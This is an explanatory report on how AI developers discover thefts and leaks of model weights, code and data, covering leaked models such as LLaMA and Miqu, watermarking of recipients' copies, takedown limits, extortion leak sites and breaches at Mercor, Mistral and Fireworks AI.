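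They also advised developers to improve their detection and, as MeriTalk reports, to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Developers would not tell the account holder. If a developer mistakes a large business customer for a distiller, that customer will get worse answers without knowing why, and the developer may never learn of its mistake.

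The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, as reported by Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

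The commerce ministry's defence doesn't address the specific allegations about fake accounts and resellers, which developers could check against their own records. The Chinese state's alleged role is harder to assess. The agencies judged that the state was likely aware of the campaigns but, as SecureWorld points out, presented no direct evidence that it had directed them.

Both warnings were about model outputs, not copied weights. A warning about copied weights would probably come through a visit or a phone call, as the FBI's warnings to other victims do. The public might never hear of it, because the agency would want to protect its source and the developer would have little reason to publicise the loss.

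## Model files that appear online

When someone posts a stolen model on a public website, the developer finds out at about the same time as everyone else, often because people are already arguing about the file on social media. A call from an FBI agent, by contrast, alerts the company privately.

Someone who has a model's weights might upload them to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, or post a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link often leads to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other without a central server. Users then run the model, compare it with known ones and publish their guesses about its origin. Once the developer hears about this, an engineer can compare the file with the company's own copies, and managers decide whether to confirm the leak, deny it or say nothing.

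A posted file is very good evidence of what the thief took, because the developer can download it. But the developer can't tell from it when or how the thief made the copy. The file also alerts the developer only if strangers take an interest in it. They notice a model that outperforms the free alternatives or carries a famous name, but they might ignore a mediocre one under an invented name.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

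The US company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a service that writes stories and draws pictures. It launched NovelAI's image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories and took source code and the image model, and a torrent of the files soon spread through 4chan. *NovelAI Tutorial*, an anonymous guide to running the model at home, includes a test prompt that a 4chan user posted on 8 October. NovelAI acknowledged the break-in within days, but it is unclear whether the company first noticed the intruder or the torrent. An anonymous post offers little to trace, so any clues to the thief's identity were more likely to be in the company's access logs.

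Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without any known break-in. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and, as CyberScoop reported, gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) reports that a torrent appeared on 4chan on 3 March. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Meta's staff could have learned of the leak. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the proposal as mockery of the application process.

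Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it defended how it had released the model and did not name a culprit. The torrent may not have been the only source of unofficial copies. A developer known as shawwn, whom The Verge interviewed on 6 March, said he had downloaded the files from Facebook, not from 4chan.

The third model appeared on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b. An anonymous 4chan user linked to them the same day. The model used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and on one benchmark it scored close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. VentureBeat reported speculation that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, or that an employee or customer had leaked it without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a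 post on X, which TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model.

Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the files appeared, but the employee may have copied them much earlier. Mensch said the main training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023), so the employee could have taken the files at any time in the following four months.

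| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files appeared | By 8 October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | About 28 January 2024 |
| Who let them out | An intruder | Probably an approved recipient | A customer's employee |
| Longest possible time from copying to posting | About two days, if the intruder took them on 6 October | One week | Four months |
| Developer's response | Confirmed the break-in, sent takedown notices | Defended its release policy | Confirmed the leak, asked for credit |

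### Intruders and authorised recipients

An outsider stole the NovelAI files, whereas Miqu, and probably LLaMA, was leaked by someone who had received the files legitimately. After an intrusion, the developer must find the vulnerability and make sure the thief no longer has access. If a recipient leaked the files, there may be no vulnerability to find, because the only relevant entry in the developer's logs is a download that it approved.

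A developer that shares a model widely should expect its files to leak. In April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations. They used the model but did not obtain its weights, though the risk of either kind of leak grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is 86% (1 − 0.999^2000).

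### How users check a leaked model

The best way to check whether a leaked model file is genuine is to compare its hash with that of an official copy. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. After the LLaMA leak, people Meta had approved for access could compare the torrent with their own files, and Vincent reports that one researcher did so and found a match.

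Archives of openly released models rely on the same check. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, examined a members-only torrent site of the same name. All 33 items in the site's public catalogue matched the original files on Hugging Face, but four carried the wrong licence, so a matching hash does not guarantee a correct label.

Without an official copy to compare against, users look for similarities. A model's configuration file lists its architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Its tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments, has a fixed vocabulary. Many online services report how many tokens a customer's text used, so a user can run the same passages through the leaked tokenizer and compare the counts. Differences would suggest that the leaked model is not the one behind the service. Matching counts prove much less, because many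 developers reuse public tokenizers and architectures. For example, Mistral had built Miqu from Meta's openly available Llama 2, so Miqu's structure could not distinguish it from the many other models based on Llama 2.

Outputs are more informative. A user can turn off random sampling in both the leaked model and the official service, give them the same prompts, and compare the answers word by word. If two unrelated models agreed on the next token 80% of the time, and each choice were independent, the chance of 100 matching tokens in a row would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. But if one model was trained on the other's answers and they agreed 97% of the time, the chance would be about 5%. Users therefore need many long answers, preferably to unusual prompts. A mismatch doesn't prove that the models are unrelated either, since compression can change an occasional word and everything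 after it. Researchers have developed more formal fingerprint tests for altered models.

Much of the published evidence on Miqu was weaker than this. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that users found Miqu equal to or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tests, and better than the company's paid Mistral Medium on some. High scores make it more plausible that a model came from a well-known developer, but two unrelated models can get the same score.

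Users of NovelAI's stolen image model checked whether their files were genuine by trying to reproduce a known NovelAI picture of the cartoon character Asuka on their own computers. An image generator starts from random noise, determined by a number called the seed, and gradually turns it into a picture. With the same model, prompt, seed and settings, it should produce nearly the same picture every time. A close match was therefore good evidence that the files were genuine, but a poor match could also result from the wrong settings.

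### Hoaxes and false alarms

An unreleased model is a good subject for a hoax because there is no official service to compare it with. By 1 November 2026, Hugging Face was hosting *numbat*, which an anonymous user called burner22 had uploaded and which was supposedly an unfinished version of Anthropic's next top model. The upload consists of 772 weight files totalling 7.72 terabytes, along with a training log and code for running the model.

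The arguments for its authenticity are weak. Burner22 says the name "numbat" appears in Anthropic source code that leaked in March 2026, so anyone who had read that code could have used it. According to the page, the files are also consistent with one another and have the architecture one would expect from Anthropic. A forger could achieve both by writing a program that fills a plausible design with numbers in the right format. Burner22 also declines to explain where the files came from.

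According to the page, the model has about 14 trillion parameters, but Hugging Face counts 6.8 trillion. The way the weights are stored may explain the difference. If the uploader packed two four-bit weights into each byte, as is common with compressed models, a program that counts bytes would report about half the true number.

A sceptic could start by checking a single 10-gigabyte file for the statistical patterns that training leaves in weights, which random numbers lack. This would expose a crude fake, but a forger could pass the check by copying weights from an open model. The uploader estimates that loading all the files would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips, which rules out most hobbyists. The suggested loading method also runs the uploader's code on the user's machine, so a fake leak could carry malicious software. A developer's staff should therefore open such files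 only on an isolated computer.

Anthropic could quickly check whether the files are genuine by comparing them with its own, but announcing the result is harder. If a developer denies each fake, people will take its silence about the next upload as confirmation, so it has some reason never to comment on any upload.

Real incidents also produce false alarms about weights. In March, Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) revealed that the company had left unpublished documents in an unsecured data store. The documents described a new model but did not include the model itself. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A post on X that drew more than 30 million views brought the leak to light, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). Anthropic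 blamed human error in packaging the release. Security Point Break (2026) reported that the company lost trade secrets, including techniques for turning Claude into a coding agent, but no weights.

Confirmed leaks of a leading developer's unreleased weights from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers can't detect a theft this way if the thief keeps the files private. Some criminals publish stolen files to pressure a victim, but even they may withhold them if the victim pays.

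As model files grow, outsiders could also take longer to recognize a stolen model that someone posts online. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can download in three hours. At that speed, 7.72 terabytes takes a week, and the user still needs the chips to run the model. Fewer people can test a model that large, so the developer may have to rely on a few well-equipped researchers or check the model itself.

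### Marking each recipient's copy

Mensch did not explain in his post what Miqu's watermark was, or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights to trace such leaks.

One way to mark each recipient's copy of a model is to choose secret positions among the weights, then raise each chosen weight slightly to represent a 1 or lower it slightly to represent a 0. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. When a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights from the copy's, reads off the ones and zeros, and looks up the sequence in its list of recipients.

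A sequence of b bits has 2^b possible values, so telling N recipients apart takes at least log2(N) bits, rounded up. That is 9 bits for 500 recipients and 6 for the 40 organisations that had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Telling apart 4,000 of their employees would take 12 bits, but each employee would need a separate copy, which is rarely practical for a file of several terabytes.

Using only nine bits, the minimum needed to give 500 recipients different sequences, is dangerous. There are only 512 such sequences, so if damage to the file flips a single bit, the result will almost always be another recipient's sequence, and the developer will accuse an innocent customer. If the developer instead chooses 40-bit sequences at random, the chance that a random sequence matches any of the 500 recipients' is about one in two billion. A damaged mark would then usually match nobody, which is much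 safer than matching the wrong recipient.

Compression is a common cause of damage to the mark. Hobbyists routinely shrink models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and therefore less precisely. Suppose this has a 20% chance of corrupting each bit of the mark. All nine bits then survive only 13% of the time. If the developer writes each bit 15 times, for a total of 135 bits, and takes the majority value, the chance of misreading a bit falls to 0.4%, and the developer reads all nine correctly 96% of the time.

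Each mark should also cover many weights, because four-bit storage allows only 16 values and can easily erase a tiny change to a single weight. The developer can recover the change by averaging over all the marked weights. If the deliberate shift is one-fiftieth of the typical rounding error, the average over n weights is √n/50 standard deviations from zero. With 40,000 weights, that is four standard deviations, and the developer would misread the bit about one time in 30,000.

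Recipients who cooperate are harder to defeat. Two customers who compare their copies can see every position where their marks differ and set those bits however they like. They can't see the positions where their marks agree. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos designed a code that uses this surviving information to identify at least one of the culprits with high probability. Its length is

100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up,

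where c is the largest number of cooperating recipients it is built to withstand and ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent one. To keep the total risk of a false accusation among 500 recipients below 1%, ε must be 1 in 50,000, and the logarithm rounds up to 11. The code then needs 4,400 bits against two cooperating recipients and 27,500 against five. At 40,000 weights per bit, 27,500 bits occupy 1.1 billion weights. That is less than 2% of a model with 70 billion, so space is not the main obstacle. The calculation leaves out deliberate attempts to scrub the mark, for example by training the model further or adding noise.

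Even a perfectly preserved mark shows only which copy a leaked file came from, not who took it. If an intruder steals a customer's copy, the mark will point to the customer, who may know nothing about the theft. If the intruder takes the developer's unmarked original, the leaked file will have no mark. Developers can reduce this second problem by also marking the copies on their own servers, so that a leaked file at least shows which system to investigate.

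### Why takedowns come too late

Developers usually respond to a public leak with copyright notices, which ask websites to remove infringing files. A Hugging Face user reposted some of Anlatan's notices in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement by Anything v3.0"), though others in the discussion doubted the user's claims. In one notice, dated 12 November 2022, 37 days after the break-in, Anlatan complained to Google about leaked NovelAI files on Google's storage service. Anlatan also asked GitHub to remove pages that linked to the stolen model and contained some of its code, and said it had caught the same GitHub user once before.

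Removing a link does not remove the file it leads to, and people copy a popular file quickly. Suppose the number of complete copies doubles every six hours. A single copy becomes about 4,000 in three days. If the developer then deletes 99% of them, the remaining 41 grow back to that number in about 40 hours. Real downloads slow as interest fades, but a takedown notice sent after five weeks is unlikely to contain the spread.

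Torrents make removal even harder because no single company hosts the files. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". LibreAGI gives members four times the usual reward for sharing a model when only one copy is left. Both sites present themselves as archives of openly released models, but people could preserve a stolen model the same way.

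Takedown notices can also remove the wrong material. After the Claude Code leak, a notice from Anthropic led GitHub to take down more than 8,100 repositories (project pages). Anthropic then narrowed its request to 96, which suggests that most of the removals were unnecessary. A rewritten version of the code stayed online, according to The Decoder. Copyright protects the way code is written, not the ideas behind it, so a takedown cannot restore a trade secret that thousands of people have read. The legal position is even less certain for weights, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers numbers produced by an automated training process.

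Mistral didn't try to remove Miqu. Mensch only joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral had less to lose because Miqu was an old model that it had already improved on. A developer that had lost its best model would have more reason to send takedown notices, which can at least keep the model off the large hosting services and discourage law-abiding companies from building products on it.

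## Extortion demands and criminal leak sites

Some thieves tell the company about the theft to get paid. They write to the company or name it on a leak site, a web page where criminals publish stolen files to force payment. Extortionists have a reason to lie about what they have stolen, so the company has to test their claims before acting on them.

### From theft to publication

The criminals first copy files, often everything they can reach with a stolen password. If they also encrypt the victim's machines, the victim notices at once, but many gangs now only copy files. The criminals then sort through the files for whatever would worry the victim most, such as source code, contracts or employees' identity documents. This can take days or months, and the victim hears nothing meanwhile.

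The extortionist then sends a private demand, usually an email with samples attached. Victims whose own monitoring missed the theft often learn of it this way. Mandiant found that the attacker notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. A sample proves that the sender has those particular files, but not that he has the rest, that he stole them himself, or that the theft was recent.

If the victim doesn't pay, the gang names it on the leak site, often with a countdown to publication. The listing alone proves almost nothing, because a gang can list a company it never breached. Some gangs skip the private demand, and then the victim may learn of the claim from a journalist who watches these sites.

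The gang may then release part of the material to show that it is serious. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that security researchers saw a familiar extortion method when thieves published material from the unreleased video game GTA VI every day for a week in August 2026. Each release gives the victim more files to check and raises its minimum estimate of how much was stolen.

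Finally, the gang publishes everything or sells it. A sale to a single buyer is worse for the victim's investigators than publication, because the listing disappears and they don't know who has the files. A listing also disappears when somebody pays the ransom or when a gang that was bluffing gives up, so investigators can't easily tell why it was removed.

### Chip companies, 2022 to 2024

Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models, discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022, according to its statement in CIO Dive (2022). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the theft the next day, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022) reports. The group said it had more than a terabyte of data and began leaking files while demanding cryptocurrency, according to Security Boulevard's *Nvidia Data, Credentials Stolen in Cyberattack*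 (2022). Nvidia confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, but did not say how much data they took.

The first large release was about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the claimed terabyte. It included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's technology for sharpening game images with a neural network. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* reports that the breach also exposed more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords, and that other hackers later cracked many of the passwords. Nvidia had only about 22,000 employees at the time, so many of the addresses must have belonged to former staff or not been assigned to individuals.

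In early March 2022, Lapsus$ published what it said was 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data. Three days later, Samsung confirmed the theft of some source code for its Galaxy devices. Samsung said it had been "recently made aware" of the breach but did not say when. The wording suggests that someone outside the company told it.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, faced two such claims. In June 2022 a group called RansomHouse said it had "450 Gb" of AMD's data. "Gb" stands for gigabits, which would make the total about 56 gigabytes, but most news reports took it as 450 gigabytes. The group dated the theft to 5 January 2022. If that is true and AMD hadn't noticed, it learned of the theft nearly six months late. RansomHouse told a reporter that it had not contacted AMD, because selling the data seemed more worthwhile than waiting for a large company to respond. AMD said only that it was investigating.

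In June 2024 a seller known as IntelBroker advertised on a criminal forum AMD's product plans, source code, finances, and staff and customer databases. AMD concluded within days that the intruder had accessed, on a vendor's website, a limited amount of information about how to assemble certain products. AMD's own network might have shown no trace of this theft.

Data about TSMC, which manufactures chips for AMD and Nvidia, was also stolen from a supplier. In late June 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit listed TSMC on its leak site and demanded $70 million. The files came from Kinmax, which supplied TSMC with computer equipment, and concerned the initial setup of servers. Kinmax said it had discovered the intrusion on the morning of 29 June, about when the listing appeared. LockBit based the size of its demand on TSMC's fame, though the stolen files did not include TSMC's chip designs or manufacturing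 methods.

### Mercor and Mistral

The clearest AI case so far also began with a supplier. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP hid password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. The poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, but thousands of companies probably downloaded them automatically, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

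Lapsus$, reportedly working with TeamPCP, put Mercor on its leak site on 30 March and offered more than four terabytes of data for auction. Mercor publicly acknowledged the attack within about two days. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes the published samples as apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggested that someone had broken into Mercor's systems but did not show that the thieves had any developer's training methods.

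It is unclear whether Mercor knew of the breach before the listing. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected contractors on 25 June, the company wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder. But according to the notice, the intruder had access from 24 March to 30 March, the day of the listing. Mercor's staff could have cut off the intruder before the listing appeared that day, or the listing could have alerted them to the breach.

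Mercor confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data, but not how much. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm handling claims against the company, breaks the alleged haul into about 3 terabytes of videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. Less than a quarter of it could be code or technical material. A developer worried about its training methods can learn very little from the four-terabyte total, since a few pages of instructions to contractors could matter more than all the videos.

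Mercor's customers had to find out what they had lost. By 4 April, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The June notice came 87 days after the listing and covered only personal information, whose loss companies must by law report to the people affected. No such law requires a supplier to tell the public that it has lost a customer's training methods, although its contract may require it to tell the customer.

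In May, TeamPCP attacked Mistral by a similar method and briefly replaced some of its public software packages with malicious versions. In a security advisory first published on 12 May, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device and reported no effect on its wider infrastructure. Within days, a forum account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories, totalling 5 gigabytes, to a single buyer for $25,000. The seller invited Mistral to bid and threatened to publish the repositories if nobody bought them within a week.

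TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral then confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. So the company knew of the attack before the sale, but may not have known that the attackers had copied internal code.

| Case | What the criminals claimed | What the company confirmed | Did it know before the claim? |
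|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Over 1 terabyte | Credentials and some proprietary information | Yes, by one day |
| Samsung, March 2022 | 190 gigabytes | Some Galaxy source code | Unclear |
| AMD, June 2022 | 450 gigabits or gigabytes | Only that it was investigating | Unclear |
| TSMC, June 2023 | No volume; demanded $70 million | Server setup data from a supplier | Unclear; the supplier found out at about the same time |
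| AMD, June 2024 | Product plans, source code, databases | Limited assembly information from a vendor's site | Unclear |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Over 4 terabytes | A download of unstated size | Unclear |
| Mistral, May 2026 | 5 gigabytes in 450 repositories | A compromised code-management system | It knew of the attack, perhaps not of the copying |

Only Nvidia gave a discovery date earlier than the criminals' claim, and outsiders can't check that date. A company has some reason to give the earliest date it honestly can, since customers think better of a victim that discovered the theft itself.

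These cases also moved unusually fast. Demands can take longer when a gang breaks into hundreds of companies at once, because it can't negotiate with them all at the same time. Nolan points out that the Cl0p gang's extortion attempts continued for months after it exploited a flaw in the file-transfer tool MOVEit in 2023. If a gang has 500 victims worth pursuing and contacts 20 a week, the last won't receive a demand for about six months.

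### How a victim tests a claim

A company can start by checking whether the hashes of the sample files match any in its own records. Many programmers use Git, which stores each version of a file under its hash, so an engineer can search for the samples there. A match shows that the file is genuine. Because the thief may have altered the file slightly, a mismatch doesn't prove that it is fake.

Git also helps to date the theft. It records changes in order, and the identifier of each change depends on all the changes before it. If the newest change in a stolen repository is from 11 May, the thief copied it on or after that date, and probably before the company's programmers made their next change on 12 May. Ordinary file timestamps are weaker evidence because anyone can edit them, and copying a file can reset them.

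Internal names are even weaker evidence of a theft. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the Mistral listing included repository names such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", but no files to download. If the names were real, they would show only that the seller had seen a list of repositories, which could have come from one employee's laptop, an error message or an old leak.

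The claimed size of a theft can rule out some of what might have been taken. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories averages about 11 megabytes each, which is plausible for code, but it is too small to include even the original weights of Mistral 7B, which take up about 14 gigabytes. For Mercor, moving four terabytes in six days would require an average of about 62 megabits per second. Many companies' cloud systems could send data that fast, so the claim is physically possible, and Mercor could check it against its records of outgoing traffic.

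The company can check whether the files came from a supplier by looking for usernames, folder names and document versions that only one partner would have. For example, a marked-up specification that AMD sent to a single vendor would suggest that the files came from that vendor. The company should also compare the samples with earlier leaks, because criminals resell old material.

A negotiator can also pick files at random from the criminal's list and ask him to produce them. If he has a fraction f of the listed files, he can meet n requests with probability fⁿ. Someone who has half the files will pass ten requests only about once in a thousand attempts, but someone who has 90% will pass 35% of the time. The test therefore exposes large bluffs quickly, but modest exaggeration takes longer to detect, since it would take 44 requests to reduce the chance of passing to 1% for someone who has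 90% of the files.

The same test works on a file of weights. The developer could ask for the thousand numbers starting at a random position and compare the reply with its own copy. Someone with only a tenth of the file would answer three such requests correctly about one time in a thousand. The answers fit into an email even if the file is several terabytes. However, by asking, the developer also shows the criminal that it takes the claim seriously, which may raise the price.

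### Bluffs and recycled thefts

Some claims are made up entirely. In February 2024 a group called Mogilevich said it had stolen 189 gigabytes of data, including source code, from the game company Epic Games. Epic found no evidence of a break-in, and within days the group admitted that it had invented the story. It said it was really targeting other criminals, by selling them fake hacking tools and fake data. A developer can therefore be falsely listed as a victim even when nobody intends to extort it.

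The LockBit gang made several doubtful claims. In June 2022 it listed Mandiant as a victim, but the files it published did not come from Mandiant's network. It seems to have wanted to publicize its complaint about a Mandiant report that linked it to a group under US sanctions. After police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, it opened a new leak site and filled it partly with old victims and companies that other gangs had attacked, according to Britain's National Crime Agency.

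On 17 September 2026, someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, and Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The claim appears to be recycled, because the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, Mistral's denial and the seller's claim to have the code could both be true. The Git test could settle the question if the seller provided whole repositories. A copy with no changes after May would suggest an old theft, though a cautious seller could have held back newer files.

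Extortionists can also threaten to release stolen code that is already public. In May 2026, hackers copied code from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and demanded money not to release it. The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* reports that the code was already public and that Grafana refused to pay.

However, criminals sometimes describe what they stole fairly accurately. TeamPCP offered GitHub's own source code for sale the same month. Early news reports put the theft at about 4,000 internal repositories. The security firm Sophos gives about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. This makes TeamPCP's claim about Mistral somewhat more credible, if the same people wrote both listings.

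These examples can't provide a false-positive rate, because journalists pay more attention to bluffs against famous companies than to listings of small ones. Many companies also never confirm or deny a claim. A developer would do better to judge each claim by its samples than to apply an average rate.

### What payment hides

A victim that pays before the gang lists it on its leak site may keep the theft off the public record. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reported that 25% of its clients paid in the last quarter of 2024. If that share were typical and gangs listed every victim that didn't pay, three-quarters of victims would appear on leak sites.

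In late 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and described the payment as a reward for reporting a security flaw. The public did not learn of the theft until the company's new chief executive disclosed it about a year later.

When a company pays an extortion demand, it hides the theft from everyone else, which puts developers at risk if the company is one of their suppliers. If Mercor had quietly paid Lapsus$ before 30 March, no listing would have alerted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would have had to rely on Mercor to tell them. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring its suppliers to report every extortion demand within a day or two, whether or not they pay.

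Criminals often break their promise to delete stolen data after a victim pays. When police examined LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. The US health company Change Healthcare paid $22 million in March 2024, and the next month a second gang demanded money for the same data. PowerSchool, which supplies software to schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thieves deleting the files. By May 2025, someone was using the data to extort individual school districts. In 2020, Coveware described one gang that showed victims fake files as proof of deletion.

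These cases came to light because the promise was broken, so they aren't evidence of how often gangs keep it. A gang that hopes to be paid again has some reason to protect its reputation, but an individual member with a copy has less. A thief who proves that he has a file by answering questions about its contents still has no way to prove later that he has kept no copy. According to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), Lapsus$ announced in July 2026 that it was disbanding, but its victims can't learn from this what happened to their files. A developer whose weights have been stolen should therefore assume that the thieves still have them, even after paying.

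### Thieves who never ask for money

Developers learn from extortion demands about thefts by people who want money soon and think the victim is the best source of it. The $25,000 price for Mistral's alleged code suggests this kind of thief. A competitor that could use the code to improve its own models would have little reason to resell it for less than the cost of one engineer, or to tell Mistral about the theft.

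Criminals can still sell stolen files to such a competitor. TeamPCP promised to sell the Mistral files only once, and a buyer acting for a foreign laboratory could have paid through an intermediary. The forum post might then be the only visible trace of the theft, so a developer should save a copy of any such post before it disappears.

An extortion demand may also lead investigators to a second intruder who made no demand, because two intruders can use the same flaw. The poisoned LiteLLM release exposed thousands of companies, but Mercor was the first to confirm publicly that the campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a volunteer group that tracks attacks. The other companies had to replace their passwords and search their own logs even if they received no demand, because someone could still have used the passwords.

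## Calls from suppliers, security researchers and journalists

Suppliers, security researchers and journalists often know about a loss before the developer does. A supplier that stores a developer's files also keeps the login records for the machines that hold those files. Researchers search the internet for databases without passwords and for keys that programmers have published by mistake. Journalists hear from people who have got into a system and want to talk about it.

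### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs and trains open AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Customers upload data to it, and some also give it keys to their own cloud storage. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026.

Someone had used Fireworks' internal credentials to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These settings included keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or live traffic (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). But some of the stolen keys could open systems that Fireworks didn't run, and its records might not show anything the intruder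 did there.

The second intrusion came through a supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Intruders broke into the company on 23 October. The next day, someone used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* ("Fireworks AI updates its security incident notice").

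On 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the first intrusion, which it had discovered 34 days earlier, was much worse than it had previously said. Its investigators found that the intruder had reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An unnamed source said that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files.

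"Incomplete models" could mean weights that Fireworks had saved near the end of a training run, which might work almost as well as the finished model, or only some of a model's files, which might be useless. The affected customers need to know which the intruder copied, but they can't tell from the public statement.

The files could also be small. Companies that adapt an open model often train only an add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. For a block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a common type of adapter consists of two blocks of 8,192 by 16. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million in the original block. At that ratio, the adapter for a 140-gigabyte model takes up about half a gigabyte, which a thief could copy in under a minute over a 100-megabit connection. The thief wouldn't need to steal the open model, because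 anyone can download it.

Fireworks linked the attacks to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this link is Fireworks' own claim. If the claim is right, the intruders probably wanted tokens they could sell quickly and had less use for the weights.

The bill is often an outside sign of LLMjacking. Google researchers quoted by Greig saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Copying model weights adds far less to the owner's bill. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical cloud price for outgoing data, copying two terabytes adds $180, which a large developer is unlikely to notice.

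### When the customers found out

Three of the affected companies have published enough to compare how they learned of the breach.

| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 9 October, from its provider | No date given | 2 November, from Fireworks |
| Its own alerts | Did not go off | Detected the activity, according to Cursor | Not mentioned |
| What the intruder reached | Driving licence data of 149,346 people | Records of coding sessions, then archived source code and support emails | AI chat transcripts |

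Uber did not name its provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The provider warned Uber on 9 October, and four days later Uber established that the intruder had accessed its data. In David's timeline, the intruder read the data on 7 October, two days before the warning. That delay is very short compared with the 26-day median for outside warnings in Mandiant's data. But Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, so if Fireworks was the provider, warning Uber that day might have prevented the theft.

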